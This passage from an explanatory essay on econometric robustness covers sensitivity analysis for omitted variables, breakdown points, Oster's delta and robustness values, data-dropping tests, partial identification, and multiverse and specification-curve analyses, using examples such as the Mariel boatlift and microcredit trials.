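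He put the argument in an equation, which for one variable of each kind is

outcome = α + (β₀ + β₁ × z) × treatment + γ × w + error

Here w is an additive confounder, which changes the outcome by the same amount with or without the treatment. On the farm, light could be one. The variable z is an interactive confounder, which changes the effect of the treatment. Rain could be one, if fertilizer works better on wet soil.

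Even in a randomized trial, chance leaves some correlation between fertilizer and light, although it shrinks as plots are added. With 100 plots the correlation is typically about 0.1, so if γ is 3 and both variables have a variance of 1, the estimate is typically off by about 0.3. The usual standard error allows for this, as it did for the trees in Leamer's 1983 example. But a farmer who notices that his fertilized plots were sunnier will want to control for light, and then perhaps for drainage and slope, so he is again choosing a specification after seeing the results.

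Interactive confounders are a more serious problem, because a larger trial does not remove them. Suppose the effect of fertilizer is −1 + 1.5 × rain. If rain averages 2 during the trial, the farmer will correctly find an average effect of 2. On a dry farm where rain is 0.5, the effect is −0.25, so fertilizer harms the crop. If rain varied during the trial, he can estimate how the effect depends on it, but other conditions could change the effect too.

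Leamer's own example was the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies, investors and Leamer himself had used past data to judge how far house prices would fall and how many borrowers would default in a recession. Their estimates were badly wrong because conditions had changed.

Angrist and Pischke had already replied to a similar objection from James Heckman, Angus Deaton and others. They said that all evidence comes from a particular time and place, and that the solution is to collect more of it. Well-designed studies of class size in several rich countries found that ten fewer pupils usually raised test scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. These results are good evidence that the effect does not vary much among similar schools, but collecting more evidence in this way does not help much with a new policy that has been tried only once.

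Even after a perfect trial, anyone who applies the result in another place should say what they assume about the differences between the two places and how the result depends on those assumptions. Ordinary regressions have the same problem when their results are applied elsewhere, so it is no reason to go back to them.

Leamer also doubted that instruments are ever exactly valid. Even the draft lottery, which was random, could have affected earnings other than through military service. Some men with low numbers may have stayed in college to avoid the draft. If this raised the average earnings of the low-number group by $100, the estimated cost of serving would be too small by $100/0.16, or $625. Dividing by a small number magnifies any flaw in the instrument, so a weak instrument has to be much closer to exactly valid than a strong one.

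### Twenty workers in Miami

A dispute over one natural experiment shows how many choices a design can leave to the researcher. In 1980 Fidel Castro let Cubans leave from the port of Mariel, and Miami's labour force grew by about 7 percent within months. The timing had nothing to do with Miami's economy. In 1990 David Card compared Miami with four other cities and found that the influx had almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers. Angrist and Pischke cite the study as an influential example of the new approach.

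George Borjas reopened the question in 2017. Many of the new arrivals had not finished high school, so he studied workers without a high school diploma. He restricted the sample to non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 and found that their wages had fallen by 10 to 30 percent. In a 2019 paper, Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov included women, non-Cuban Hispanics and a wider range of ages. They compared Miami with a weighted average of other cities and found no significant fall in wages.

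All three studies used the same boatlift, so its randomness could not resolve their disagreement. Borjas had reasons for his exclusions, such as the possibility that Hispanic workers in the data were themselves recent immigrants. But in one of the surveys he used, his definition left only about twenty Miami workers a year. If individual wages have a standard deviation of around 50 percent, the average for twenty workers has a standard error of about 11 percent, so chance could explain much of a fall of that size in any one year.

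Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt found another possible explanation. The share of Black men in Borjas's Miami group rose sharply around the time of the boatlift, because the survey had begun to reach more low-income Black men. They earned less on average, so the group's average wage would have fallen even if no one's pay had changed. Borjas disputes that this explains his result.

Card's broader finding has held up better because it does not depend on such a small group, but it still rests on a single boatlift to a single city. Anything else that happened to Miami in the early 1980s is mixed up with the immigrants' effect, and interviewing more of the city's workers would not separate them. Angrist and Alan Krueger demonstrated this problem in 1999 by applying Card's method to 1994, when the American government diverted a second wave of Cubans before they reached Florida. Black unemployment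 in Miami rose relative to the comparison cities anyway. Economists have since developed ways to calculate how large such a divergence must be to overturn a difference-in-differences result.

### Results that rest on one observation

Young (2022), in *Consistency without Inference*, re-ran 1,309 instrumental-variable regressions from 30 papers in the American Economic Association's journals. He kept the published specifications and assumed the instruments were valid, but deleted observations, or whole clusters of related observations where the original papers had grouped their data.

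In the average paper, removing a single observation or cluster was enough to make 39 percent of the significant results insignificant at the 5 percent level. Removing two did so for at least 58 percent. Headline results were nearly as sensitive, at 38 percent for one removal and 49 percent for two. Removing one observation or cluster could also make 37 percent of the insignificant results significant.

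Young chose the most damaging deletion each time, a test so harsh that a barely significant result will often fail it even if nothing is wrong. But the failures were concentrated where one would expect real fragility, in papers where one observation or cluster supplied much of the variation in the instrument that remained after accounting for the controls. That share was 18 percent in the average paper. One deletion could overturn 16 percent of the significant results in the third of papers with the lowest shares, compared with 57 percent in the third with the highest. Some regressions with thousands of observations were just as sensitive to a single deletion.

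Economists use instrumental variables because they think ordinary regression is biased. Young also found that the two methods often gave very different estimates, sometimes with opposite signs, but that the instrumental-variable estimates were so imprecise that they could rarely rule out the ordinary ones. The ordinary regressions may still have been biased.

An influential observation may still be accurate. Forneron (2023), in *Occasionally Misspecified*, examined two published instrumental-variable results, one on trade and inflation and the other on segregation and the quality of government, that depended heavily on a few observations. When he used a method that limits the influence of such observations, the standard errors became much smaller. Readers need to know which countries drive an estimate so they can ask whether anything about those countries is odd.

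### Searching within a design

A researcher with a good design can still try several versions and report the best. In a 2020 paper, Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes looked for signs of this in more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals. If nobody selected results, about as many test statistics should fall just above the threshold for significance as just below it. They found too many just above, especially in instrumental-variable studies and to a lesser extent in difference-in-differences studies. The problem was smaller in randomized trials and regression discontinuity studies.

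This pattern fits the view that a design helps by leaving researchers fewer choices. Researchers who use an instrument have to choose it as well as the controls and the sample, and their estimates are often noisy enough for small changes to matter. But journals that reject insignificant results would produce some of the same pattern even if no researcher searched across specifications. Sebastian Kranz and Peter Pütz showed that rounding in published tables had distorted the counts. After they corrected for it, the evidence at the 5 percent threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables.

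Researchers running randomized trials can still be tempted to report results selectively, since a trial may measure dozens of outcomes. In a later study of nearly 16,000 tests from such trials, Brodeur and other colleagues found that registering a trial in advance made no visible difference to the signs of selective reporting. There were fewer signs when researchers had also written a complete analysis plan.

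## How far must an assumption fail before the conclusion changes?

An analysis plan can stop a researcher from searching for a preferred result, but it can't show that its assumptions are true. And no list of specifications can include a variable that nobody measured. Many statisticians therefore start from the conclusion and calculate its breakdown point, which is the smallest failure of an assumption that would overturn it.

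In the farm example, regressing yield on fertilizer alone gave a slope of 3.5, so the true effect is 3.5 minus the omitted-variable bias. Suppose the farmer is sure that light rises by no more than 0.5 with each unit of fertilizer. For fertilizer to have no effect, a unit of light would have to add at least 7 to the yield. If agronomists have never seen it add more than 4, he can conclude that fertilizer helps, even though he hasn't measured light.

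### Smoking and the missing gene

Freidling and Zhao (2023), in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, credit Jerome Cornfield and colleagues with the first sensitivity analysis of this kind, in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, and the statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might make people both smoke and get cancer. If smoking were harmless and only people with the gene got lung cancer, the gene would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference. If some people without the gene also got cancer, it would have to be more than nine times as common. A gene that more than one in nine non-smokers carry could not be nine times as common among smokers, so it could not explain the difference, and nobody could name a plausible gene that met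 these conditions.

Paul Rosenbaum later developed a version for studies that match each treated person with a similar untreated one. If no hidden factor influenced who was treated, each member of a pair was equally likely to get the treatment. Rosenbaum supposes that a hidden factor could have multiplied one member's odds of treatment by up to Γ, which would raise that member's chance of being the treated one to as much as Γ/(1 + Γ). He then recalculates the significance test for the worst case.

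For example, suppose the treated person does worse in 70 of 100 pairs. If Γ is 1, the probability that a harmless treatment would produce at least 70 such pairs is less than 1 in 10,000. If Γ is 1.5, that probability could be as high as 2.5 percent, and at a Γ of about 1.6 it could exceed 5 percent. In a study of welders that *confoundvis* (2026) uses as an example, the corresponding Γ was 3.87, so only a hidden factor that almost quadrupled the odds of exposure could explain the result.

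### What a stable coefficient implies

Economists have long made an informal version of this argument. They add controls to a regression, and if the estimate hardly moves, they say the variables they couldn't measure probably don't matter much either. Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber formalized the idea in 2005 in research on Catholic schools, and Emily Oster extended it in 2019.

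Oster's point was that a stable coefficient is reassuring only if the controls help to explain the outcome. Adding a column of random numbers to a regression won't change the coefficient much, but that says nothing about omitted variables. Her best-known formula is

adjusted effect = b₁ + (b₁ − b₀) × (R²max − R²₁)/(R²₁ − R²₀)

Here b₀ and R²₀ come from the regression without controls, and b₁ and R²₁ come from the regression with them. R²max is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression would explain if it also included the hidden variables. Researchers have to guess R²max, and they usually set it to either 1.3 times R²₁ or 1.

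Suppose that adding controls lowers the fertilizer coefficient from 3.5 to 3 and raises R² from 0.3 to 0.5. If R²max is 0.65, the adjusted effect is 3 − 0.5 × 0.15/0.2, or about 2.6. If the same controls had raised R² only to 0.32, the adjusted effect would be 3 − 0.5 × 0.33/0.02, or about −5. The coefficient falls by 0.5 in both cases, but in the second case the controls explain only another 2 percent of the variance, so the remaining variables could change the estimate much more.

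The formula requires the hidden variables to be uncorrelated with the measured controls, and the controls to influence the treatment in the same proportions as they influence the outcome. It also sets a ratio called δ to 1. δ is defined using two indexes, one of the measured controls and one of the hidden variables, with each variable weighted by its effect on the outcome. It is the coefficient from regressing the treatment on the hidden index alone, divided by the coefficient from regressing the treatment on the measured index alone. Researchers usually describe a δ of 1 as meaning that the hidden variables are as important for selection into treatment as the measured ones.

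Oster also showed how to drop the assumption about proportions and find the value of δ at which the true effect would be zero. By convention, a result counts as robust if this value is above 1.

### The sign can flip before the estimate reaches zero

Masten and Poirier (2026), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found a serious problem with this convention. Even if a δ of 4 would bring an effect to zero, a smaller δ could make it negative, contrary to what most readers assume. This is possible because the true effect for a given δ is a solution to a cubic equation, which can have up to three solutions. As δ changes, a new solution can appear on the other side of zero without the estimate having passed through zero.

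Masten and Poirier proved that, apart from some exceptional cases, a δ of 1 or less is enough to make a change of sign possible. Suppose the controls and a hidden variable together almost completely determine the treatment. The treatment then has little independent variation left, so the coefficients in the full regression can be enormous. The two indexes become enormous too, so the coefficient from regressing the treatment on either of them shrinks towards zero. Both coefficients shrink at the same rate, so their ratio, δ, ends up close to 1. With 1 as the cutoff, no result is robust to a change of sign.

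One of their examples is a 2017 study of 229 German towns by Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, which found that more people joined the Nazi Party in towns with more clubs and associations per head. With an R²max of 1, the effect of associations is exactly zero only if δ is −32, which makes the finding look extremely robust. But the effect can be negative when δ is only 0.586. The usual adjusted effect is 0.53, compared with an original estimate of 0.17. Without the assumption about proportions, a δ of 1 is consistent with an effect of either −0.09 or 1.89, and a δ of 0.99 also allows an effect of −18.7.

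Nobody would believe an effect of −18.7, and Masten and Poirier suggest that researchers state how large a bias they consider possible. If the bias in this study is at most twice the original estimate and R²max is 1.3 times R²₁, δ must reach 2.83 before the sign can change. If R²max is 1, a δ of 0.68 is still enough. The conclusion therefore depends on how much of the variation in party membership the regression could ever explain, which is hard to judge.

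They also re-examined 29 regressions from leading journals that had passed the usual test. The median δ needed to reduce the effect to zero was 2.46, but the median needed to change its sign was only 1.21, even when they limited the bias to ten times the original estimate. At the 90th percentile, the two values were 13.22 and 1.66. A large δ is therefore much weaker evidence than most readers thought. The original findings may still be right, since the most extreme cases require a hidden variable that nearly determines the treatment, which is often implausible.

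The ratio is also hard to interpret. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, pointed out that δ depends on how the hidden variables relate to the outcome as well as to the treatment. With one control and one hidden variable of equal variance, δ is 1 whether the hidden variable is ten times or a tenth as strongly related to both treatment and outcome as the control is.

The assumption that hidden variables are uncorrelated with the controls is doubtful too. A study that controls for income but not wealth would violate it. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, developed a method that doesn't need this assumption and compares the hidden variables with the controls separately for treatment and outcome. For one survey question about cutting spending on the poor, the breakdown point was about 3 percent when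 they put no limit on how strongly the hidden variables affected the outcome, and 54 percent when they did. They acknowledge that whether 54 percent is high enough to call the result robust is a subjective judgment.

### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett proposed a measure that uses shares of variance instead of ratios. Their starting point is the omitted-variable formula, rewritten as

bias = se × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D/(1 − R²_D))

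Here se is the standard error of the estimate, and df is the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. The hidden variable explains a share R²_D of the variance in the treatment that the controls leave unexplained. It explains a share R²_Y of the variance in the outcome that the controls and the treatment together leave unexplained. Freidling and Zhao trace a version of this formula to William Cochran in 1938.

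The robustness value, RV, is the share that a hidden variable would have to explain of both treatment and outcome to bring the estimate to zero. Setting both shares to RV and the bias equal to the estimate gives

RV²/(1 − RV) = f², where f = |t|/√df

and the solution is

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Anyone can calculate this from a published regression table. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey about the violence in Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and an allied militia, the Janjaweed, attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People injured in the attacks held more favourable attitudes to peace than others from the same village, by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. The t-statistic was 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so:

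- f = 4.18/√783 = 0.149
- f² = 0.0223 and f⁴ = 0.0005
- RV = ½(√0.0898 − 0.0223) = 0.139

A hidden variable that explained 13.9 percent of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes would be enough to reduce the estimate to zero. One that explained 7.6 percent of both would be enough to make the estimate insignificant at the 5 percent level. In the worst case, where the variable explained all the remaining variance in attitudes, it would need to explain only 2.2 percent of the remaining variance in injury to reduce the estimate to zero.

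The robustness value doesn't rise just because the sample is larger. If a survey with a million degrees of freedom gave the same t-statistic of 4.18, f would be 0.00418 and RV would be about 0.4 percent. The estimate would be just as statistically significant, but a very weak hidden variable could account for it. In this respect the measure reflects Leamer's distinction between sampling and misspecification uncertainty.

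Even a weak omitted variable can undermine an instrumental-variable estimate. *confoundvis* applies a version of this analysis to David Card's study of schooling and wages, which used living near a college as the instrument. An omitted variable that explained 0.7 percent of the remaining variance in both the instrument and wages would make the estimate statistically insignificant.

### As strong as gender

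To judge whether a variable could plausibly explain 13.9 percent of the residual variance in both the treatment and the outcome, Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing it with a variable in the data. For the Darfur study, they chose gender. They argue that within a village the bombing was crude and the attackers knew almost nothing about individuals, but the Janjaweed singled out women for sexual violence. Gender was therefore probably the strongest influence on who suffered harm.

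A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12 percent of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1 percent of the variance in injury. With these values, the bias formula gives 0.023 × √(783 × 0.12 × 0.01/0.99), or about 0.022, which would lower the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075. A variable three times as strong as gender would leave about a third of the original estimate, and the result would no longer be significant. Anyone who thinks the finding is spurious has to explain what variable could be more than three times as strong as gender.

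Leaving out the hidden variable can distort the apparent strength of the measured one, which makes that strength an unreliable benchmark. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect, one measured confounder, and one hidden confounder exactly like it. The regression without the hidden confounder estimated an effect of 0.5. When they used the measured confounder's apparent strength as the benchmark, the adjusted effect was 0.31, so the result looked robust to a hidden variable of the same kind. Their corrected benchmark gave an adjusted effect of zero, the true value.

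Later papers extend the method to other kinds of regression. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) covers regressions that give some observations more weight than others, and again uses gender as the benchmark for Darfur. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) covers treatments assigned to whole groups, as when every household in a village gets the same program.

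All versions assume that the regression would give the right answer if it included the hidden variable. In the leaf-area example, the regression that controls for leaf area estimates the effect of fertilizer at −0.5, although the true effect is 1.5. The estimate's robustness value is about 30 percent, more than twice the figure for Darfur, because the error comes from including the wrong control.

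### Trends that are not quite parallel

Difference-in-differences relies on the assumption that two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel before the policy. But a test with few years of data often fails to detect a real difference, and the trends could still diverge later, as they did in Miami in 1994.

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2023) replaced the pass-or-fail test with a breakdown value. One of their methods assumes that after the policy, the difference between the groups drifts in any year by at most M̄ times its largest yearly drift before the policy. Suppose the largest earlier drift was 1 percentage point and the estimated effect is 4 points in both the first and third years. Ignoring sampling error, the first-year effect is between 4 − M̄ and 4 + M̄. This range first includes zero when M̄ is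 4, which is the breakdown value. By the third year the drift could have accumulated to 3M̄, so the breakdown value falls to 1.33. Long-run effects are therefore usually harder to defend than immediate ones.

The other method suits groups that were already drifting apart steadily. It assumes that the slope of that drift changes by at most M from one year to the next. If M is zero, the earlier trend continues in a straight line, and the researcher subtracts it from the estimate.

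*How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) applies both methods to the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. The data, described in *Sensitivity Analysis for Parallel Trends in Difference-in-Differences Using honestdid in Stata*, cover low-income adults without children in 22 states that expanded the program in 2014 and 16 that never did. The simple estimate is that expansion raised insurance coverage by 6.18 percentage points.

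The earlier trends easily pass the usual test, with a p-value of 0.518, according to *HonestDiD*, an interactive version of the example. The breakdown value for M̄ is between 1.5 and 2, so the conclusion that coverage rose holds even if the drift is somewhat larger than any seen before 2014. For the second method, the breakdown value is a change in slope of between 1.5 and 2 percentage points a year.

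These figures use the years before the policy as the benchmark, which works well only if the same forces affected the states throughout. A recession that hit only the expanding states in 2014, for example, could cause a much larger drift than any in the earlier data. If the earlier years happened to be calm, M̄ will also make the result look more robust than it is.

### Removing a few observations

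Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how small a share of the data could be removed to reverse a conclusion. Young had deleted one or two observations at a time from published regressions, but checking every larger group takes far too long. With 400 observations, there are about a billion ways to drop four, and checking them all at one second each would take 33 years.

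Broderick and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. They give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the estimate changes as each weight falls towards zero. This rate is the observation's influence. In a regression with one explanatory variable x, measured from its average, it is

influence = x × residual/(N × variance of x)

where N is the number of observations. An observation is influential if it has both an unusual x and an outcome far from the line. The computer sorts the observations by influence, adds up the largest ones in the relevant direction until the total is enough to reverse the result, and then reruns the regression without them to check.

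They applied the method to seven randomized trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor households. The table shows how many households they had to drop to change the sign of the estimated effect on business profits, and how many to get a statistically significant result with the opposite sign.

| Country | Estimated effect (standard error) | Dropped to change the sign | Dropped for a significant opposite result |
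|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 (1.17%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 (0.03%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 (0.09%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.3 (0.2) | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 (0.20%) | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |

Dropping one of the more than 16,500 households in the Mexican trial changed the sign of microcredit's estimated effect on profits. The approximation predicted that the estimate would rise by 4.95, from −4.55 to 0.40, and rerunning the regression without that household gave 0.40. Without the 15 most influential households, the estimate was 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, so a researcher would have reported that microcredit raised profits.

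None of the original estimates was significant at the 5 percent level, so there was already little reason to trust their signs. The Oregon Medicaid experiment is a stronger example. The state chose by lottery who could apply for coverage, and the estimated effect of having coverage was a 9.9 percentage point increase (standard error 1.8) in the share of people who said their health was not poor. Dropping 155 of about 23,000 people removed the effect, and dropping 219 produced a significant negative one. By contrast, in a study of a Mexican cash-transfer program, reversing the estimated effect on poor households in the last period required dropping 697 observations, or 6.6 percent of the sample.

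Larger samples do not solve the problem. If the observations' influences on the estimate are normally distributed, dropping the 1 percent that most support its sign can reverse that sign whenever the t-statistic is below about 0.0266 × √N. This threshold is about 2.7 with 10,000 observations and 27 with a million. Even a correct model with no unusual observations can fail this test if the effect is small compared with the variation in the data.

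The meaning of a failure is debatable, because the procedure removes exactly the people whose results most favour the conclusion, and hardly any real process loses data that way. If the sample is random and the question is about the population it came from, the ordinary standard error is the right guide. Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding results that fail. They are more concerned about people who refuse to answer surveys and about using results to set policy in places that differ slightly from the one studied. For example, a finding that depends on 1 percent of the people studied in Oregon might not hold in Ohio.

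The approximation can also fail. Broderick and colleagues used it to find observations whose removal would make the effect of microcredit appear more similar across countries, but removing the observations it chose made the effect appear less similar. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines such failures. One cause is masking, in which two outliers lie close together. Removing either one changes little because the other still pulls on the regression line, so the sum of their separate influences understates the effect of removing both. Rerunning the regression without the chosen observations can confirm that a result is fragile but can't prove that it is robust. Researchers have since used the same test on rankings of AI models.

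### Starting from weak assumptions

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has worked in the other direction since around 1990, starting with what the data show under almost no assumptions and adding assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the answer. Economists call this partial identification because the data narrow the effect to an interval rather than an exact value.

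Suppose 40 percent of a group take a training course. Afterwards 60 percent of those who took it have jobs, compared with 50 percent of the others. If everyone had taken the course, the share with jobs would have been between 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent, if none of the others had found work, and 24 + 60 = 84 percent, if all of them had. If nobody had taken it, the share would have been between 30 and 70 percent by the same reasoning. The effect is therefore between 24 − 70 = −46 and 84 − 30 = 54 percentage points.

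Without further assumptions, this interval is always 100 points wide, so it always includes zero. If the course can't prevent anyone from getting a job, the effect is between 0 and 54 points. If the people who chose the course would have done at least as well as the others whether both groups took it or neither did, the effect is at most the 10-point difference in the raw data. Together, the two assumptions give a range of 0 to 10 points.

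A sceptic can see what each assumption contributes and reject whichever one he doubts. The death penalty bounds from 1975 and 1977 data worked this way, and the sign of the estimated effect changed with the assumptions. Leamer also wanted to report a range of conclusions, but he got his ranges by varying the controls in a regression. Manski doesn't need a regression, so his widest intervals also allow for unmeasured variables.

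However, the most credible interval is often too wide to be useful. A breakdown analysis instead starts with strong assumptions and weakens one until the interval reaches zero. This gives a more definite answer, but only about the assumption being weakened. The Darfur calculation, for example, still assumes that people reported their injuries accurately.

### Who chooses the benchmark?

Leamer's critics complained that his lists of doubtful variables were arbitrary, and that whether a result was robust could depend on the limits chosen for a set of assumptions. Reporting a breakdown point removes part of this problem. The farmer could report that the sign is in doubt only if the centre of his prior can fall below −0.5, and let readers decide whether it can, instead of choosing a lower limit himself.

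But readers need some way to decide how strong a hidden variable could be, and that brings back arbitrary choices. If Cinelli and Hazlett had chosen a benchmark variable with little connection to injury or attitudes, a hidden variable ten times as strong might have looked harmless. They warn that weak benchmarks make results look better, and decline to set a universal threshold. A robustness value of 15 percent may be reassuring if the researcher knows how people came to receive the treatment, but worthless otherwise. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) also notes that interpreting such measures usually requires direct judgments about how large the biases could plausibly be.

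Another weakness of comparisons with measured variables is that chance partly determines which variables are measured. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) models the selection of relevant variables into a dataset as random. The same hidden bias then gives different values of a sensitivity measure in different draws, and the paper proposes formal criteria for choosing among measures on that basis. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) connects the changes in results when researchers vary their controls to measures of hidden bias, but cautions that these changes need not be a guide to those measures. Researchers tend to measure the confounders they already know about, so the remaining ones may be weaker. They may also be the hardest to measure, such as ambition or political beliefs.

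The choice of scale affects how a result sounds. For a study of heart catheterization in critically ill patients, *confoundvis* reports a robustness value of 6.2 percent and an E-value, a modern version of Cornfield's calculation, of 1.7. A hidden variable that multiplied both the chance of treatment and the risk of death by 1.7 could therefore explain the result. An E-value of 1.7 may sound more impressive than a robustness value of 6.2 percent.

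Benchmarks can also change with time. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* finds that smoking has become more closely tied to socioeconomic status. Once researchers control for status, less variation in smoking remains, so a given hidden variable causes more bias. Estimates of the effect of smoking on lung cancer are therefore more sensitive to hidden variables in recent data, even though the biology hasn't changed.

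The arbitrary choice is now the benchmark rather than the list of specifications. This is still an improvement, because critics have to say how strong their hidden variable is, and the researcher has to explain why nothing that strong exists. An expert on Darfur can contribute to that argument without knowing any econometrics.

### How often researchers use these measures

Surveys collected by Freidling and Zhao suggest that most researchers outside economics did no sensitivity analysis. Among 135 articles with statistical analysis in leading medical journals in January 2012, 36 included a sensitivity analysis. In nutrition research, 18 of 100 sampled articles did. Cinelli and Hazlett found that only four of 64 political science papers from 2017 that claimed to identify a cause without an experiment went beyond trying different specifications.

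Economists have adopted Oster's method much more widely. Masten and Poirier found 31 papers that used it in the top five economics journals between 2019 and 2021. That is more papers per year than used two-stage least squares, the standard method for instrumental variables. Six cited Oster only to support an informal discussion. Fourteen reported the δ that would bring the effect to zero, but only three of those tried more than one value of R²max. None reported the δ that would change the effect's sign, although at least one described its figure as the amount of selection needed to do so.

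Thirteen papers reported an adjusted effect, and eleven of them used only δ = 1, the value near which the possible effects vary most. None of the papers that relied on the simple formula discussed whether the controls influenced treatment and outcome in the same proportions. Two papers used an incorrect version of the equation, and the published δ values in the study of German towns were also wrong. Many authors seem to have reported a single number without examining the assumptions behind it.

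## How much do results differ when many defensible analyses are run?

A breakdown point measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to overturn a conclusion, but not how much competent analysts disagree in practice. Researchers have measured that disagreement by having one team run every combination of the choices it considers defensible, or by having many teams analyse the same data separately.

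### Nineteen tests for foreign aid

An early study of the first kind took its alternatives from the literature. Around 2000, economists were arguing about whether foreign aid makes poor countries grow faster. Craig Burnside and David Dollar found that aid raised growth where economic policies were good. Others found that it worked everywhere but with diminishing returns, worked best in countries with difficult economic conditions, or worked only outside the tropics. These studies also measured aid and policy differently, used different controls and covered different periods.

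In *The Anarchy of Numbers*, Roodman (2004) borrowed Leamer's word for such differences, "whimsy". He knew that anyone can overturn a regression result by trying enough changes, so he wanted a list of tests that was not arbitrary. Twelve of his 19 tests applied a choice from one study to the others, three changed a doubtful definition of export price shocks, and four used newer data. He changed about one thing at a time and ran 86 checks on eight regressions from seven studies.

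Burnside and Dollar's result was among the weakest. It depended on the coefficient for aid multiplied by an index of good policy. That coefficient had a t-statistic of 2.61, which stayed above 2 in only two of the 13 tests that applied. Burnside and Dollar had already excluded five outliers, and when Roodman excluded seven more observations, from Botswana, Gabon, Mali and Zambia, the coefficient fell from 0.19 to −0.05. In general, changing the sample weakened the results more than changing the controls did.

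The finding about the tropics held up best. It failed only when Roodman averaged the data over 12 years instead of four, which left just 116 observations. That test overturned every result he tried it on, so it may have been too strict. He also doubted that distance from the equator directly determines whether aid works.

Roodman preferred to give readers a list of results short enough to judge for themselves, rather than a score. Two of his three measures of aid had a correlation of 0.97, so a regression that survived a switch to one would almost certainly survive a switch to the other. Averaging over all the tests, as Sala-i-Martin did with his regressions, would have counted this as two separate successes.

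### Every combination at once

A multiverse analysis runs every combination of a list of defensible choices and reports all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced it for the choices that turn raw records into a dataset. They illustrated it with two studies, of 275 and 502 women, which had reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects religious and political attitudes in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships.

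The original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, how to estimate when the next period would start, and whom to exclude for irregular cycles or uncertain dates. They also had to classify women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could mean either single or committed. Steegen et al. took most of their alternatives from the same research group's other papers. Removing contradictory combinations left 120 versions of the first study and 210 of the second.

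| Outcome | Published p-value | Versions run | Significant at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |

The first row is the most damaging, because the published result was one of only seven significant results among 120. In the other rows, which analyses gave significant results is more informative than the percentage that did. The result for social attitudes was almost always significant when "dating" women counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question on the form would have settled how to classify these women and reduced the two multiverses to 40 and 70 versions.

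Steegen et al. point out that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the data, doesn't solve this problem because readers still see only one version. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a commentary on their proposal, adds that stating a hypothesis in advance can even encourage researchers to construct data that support it.

### The specification curve

A multiverse analysis has no built-in test of whether there is an effect. If 49 percent of the versions are significant, it is hard to know what to conclude, because all of them use the same people. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, a draft of a paper published in 2020, proposed a procedure that includes one. It has three steps:

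1. List every decision in the analysis and every reasonable option for each one. Form all the combinations, then remove any that are invalid or nearly duplicate another.
2. Estimate them all and plot the estimates from smallest to largest. Under each estimate, mark the choices that produced it, so that readers can see which choices matter.
3. Create many datasets in which there is no effect, run all the specifications on each one, and compare the resulting curves with the real one.

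If there are too many combinations to run, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of a few thousand. This gives a good idea of the typical estimate but can miss the extremes. Knaeble and colleagues designed a search algorithm to find those.

Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a 2014 study which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics soon published four letters proposing other specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions, such as which storms to exclude and how to measure femininity, and combined the options into 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Of these estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

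To create data with no effect, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times. Shuffling breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else unchanged, including how closely the specifications resemble one another. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the real data gave no sign of an effect. It was also not unusual for so many estimates to have the same sign (p = 0.156).

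The second example was an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés, some with distinctively Black names. Those résumés received fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85. None of the 500 shuffled datasets produced as many significant results (p < 0.002). But the test based on signs alone gave a p-value of 0.125, even though all 90 estimates had the same sign, because specifications this similar often agree by chance.

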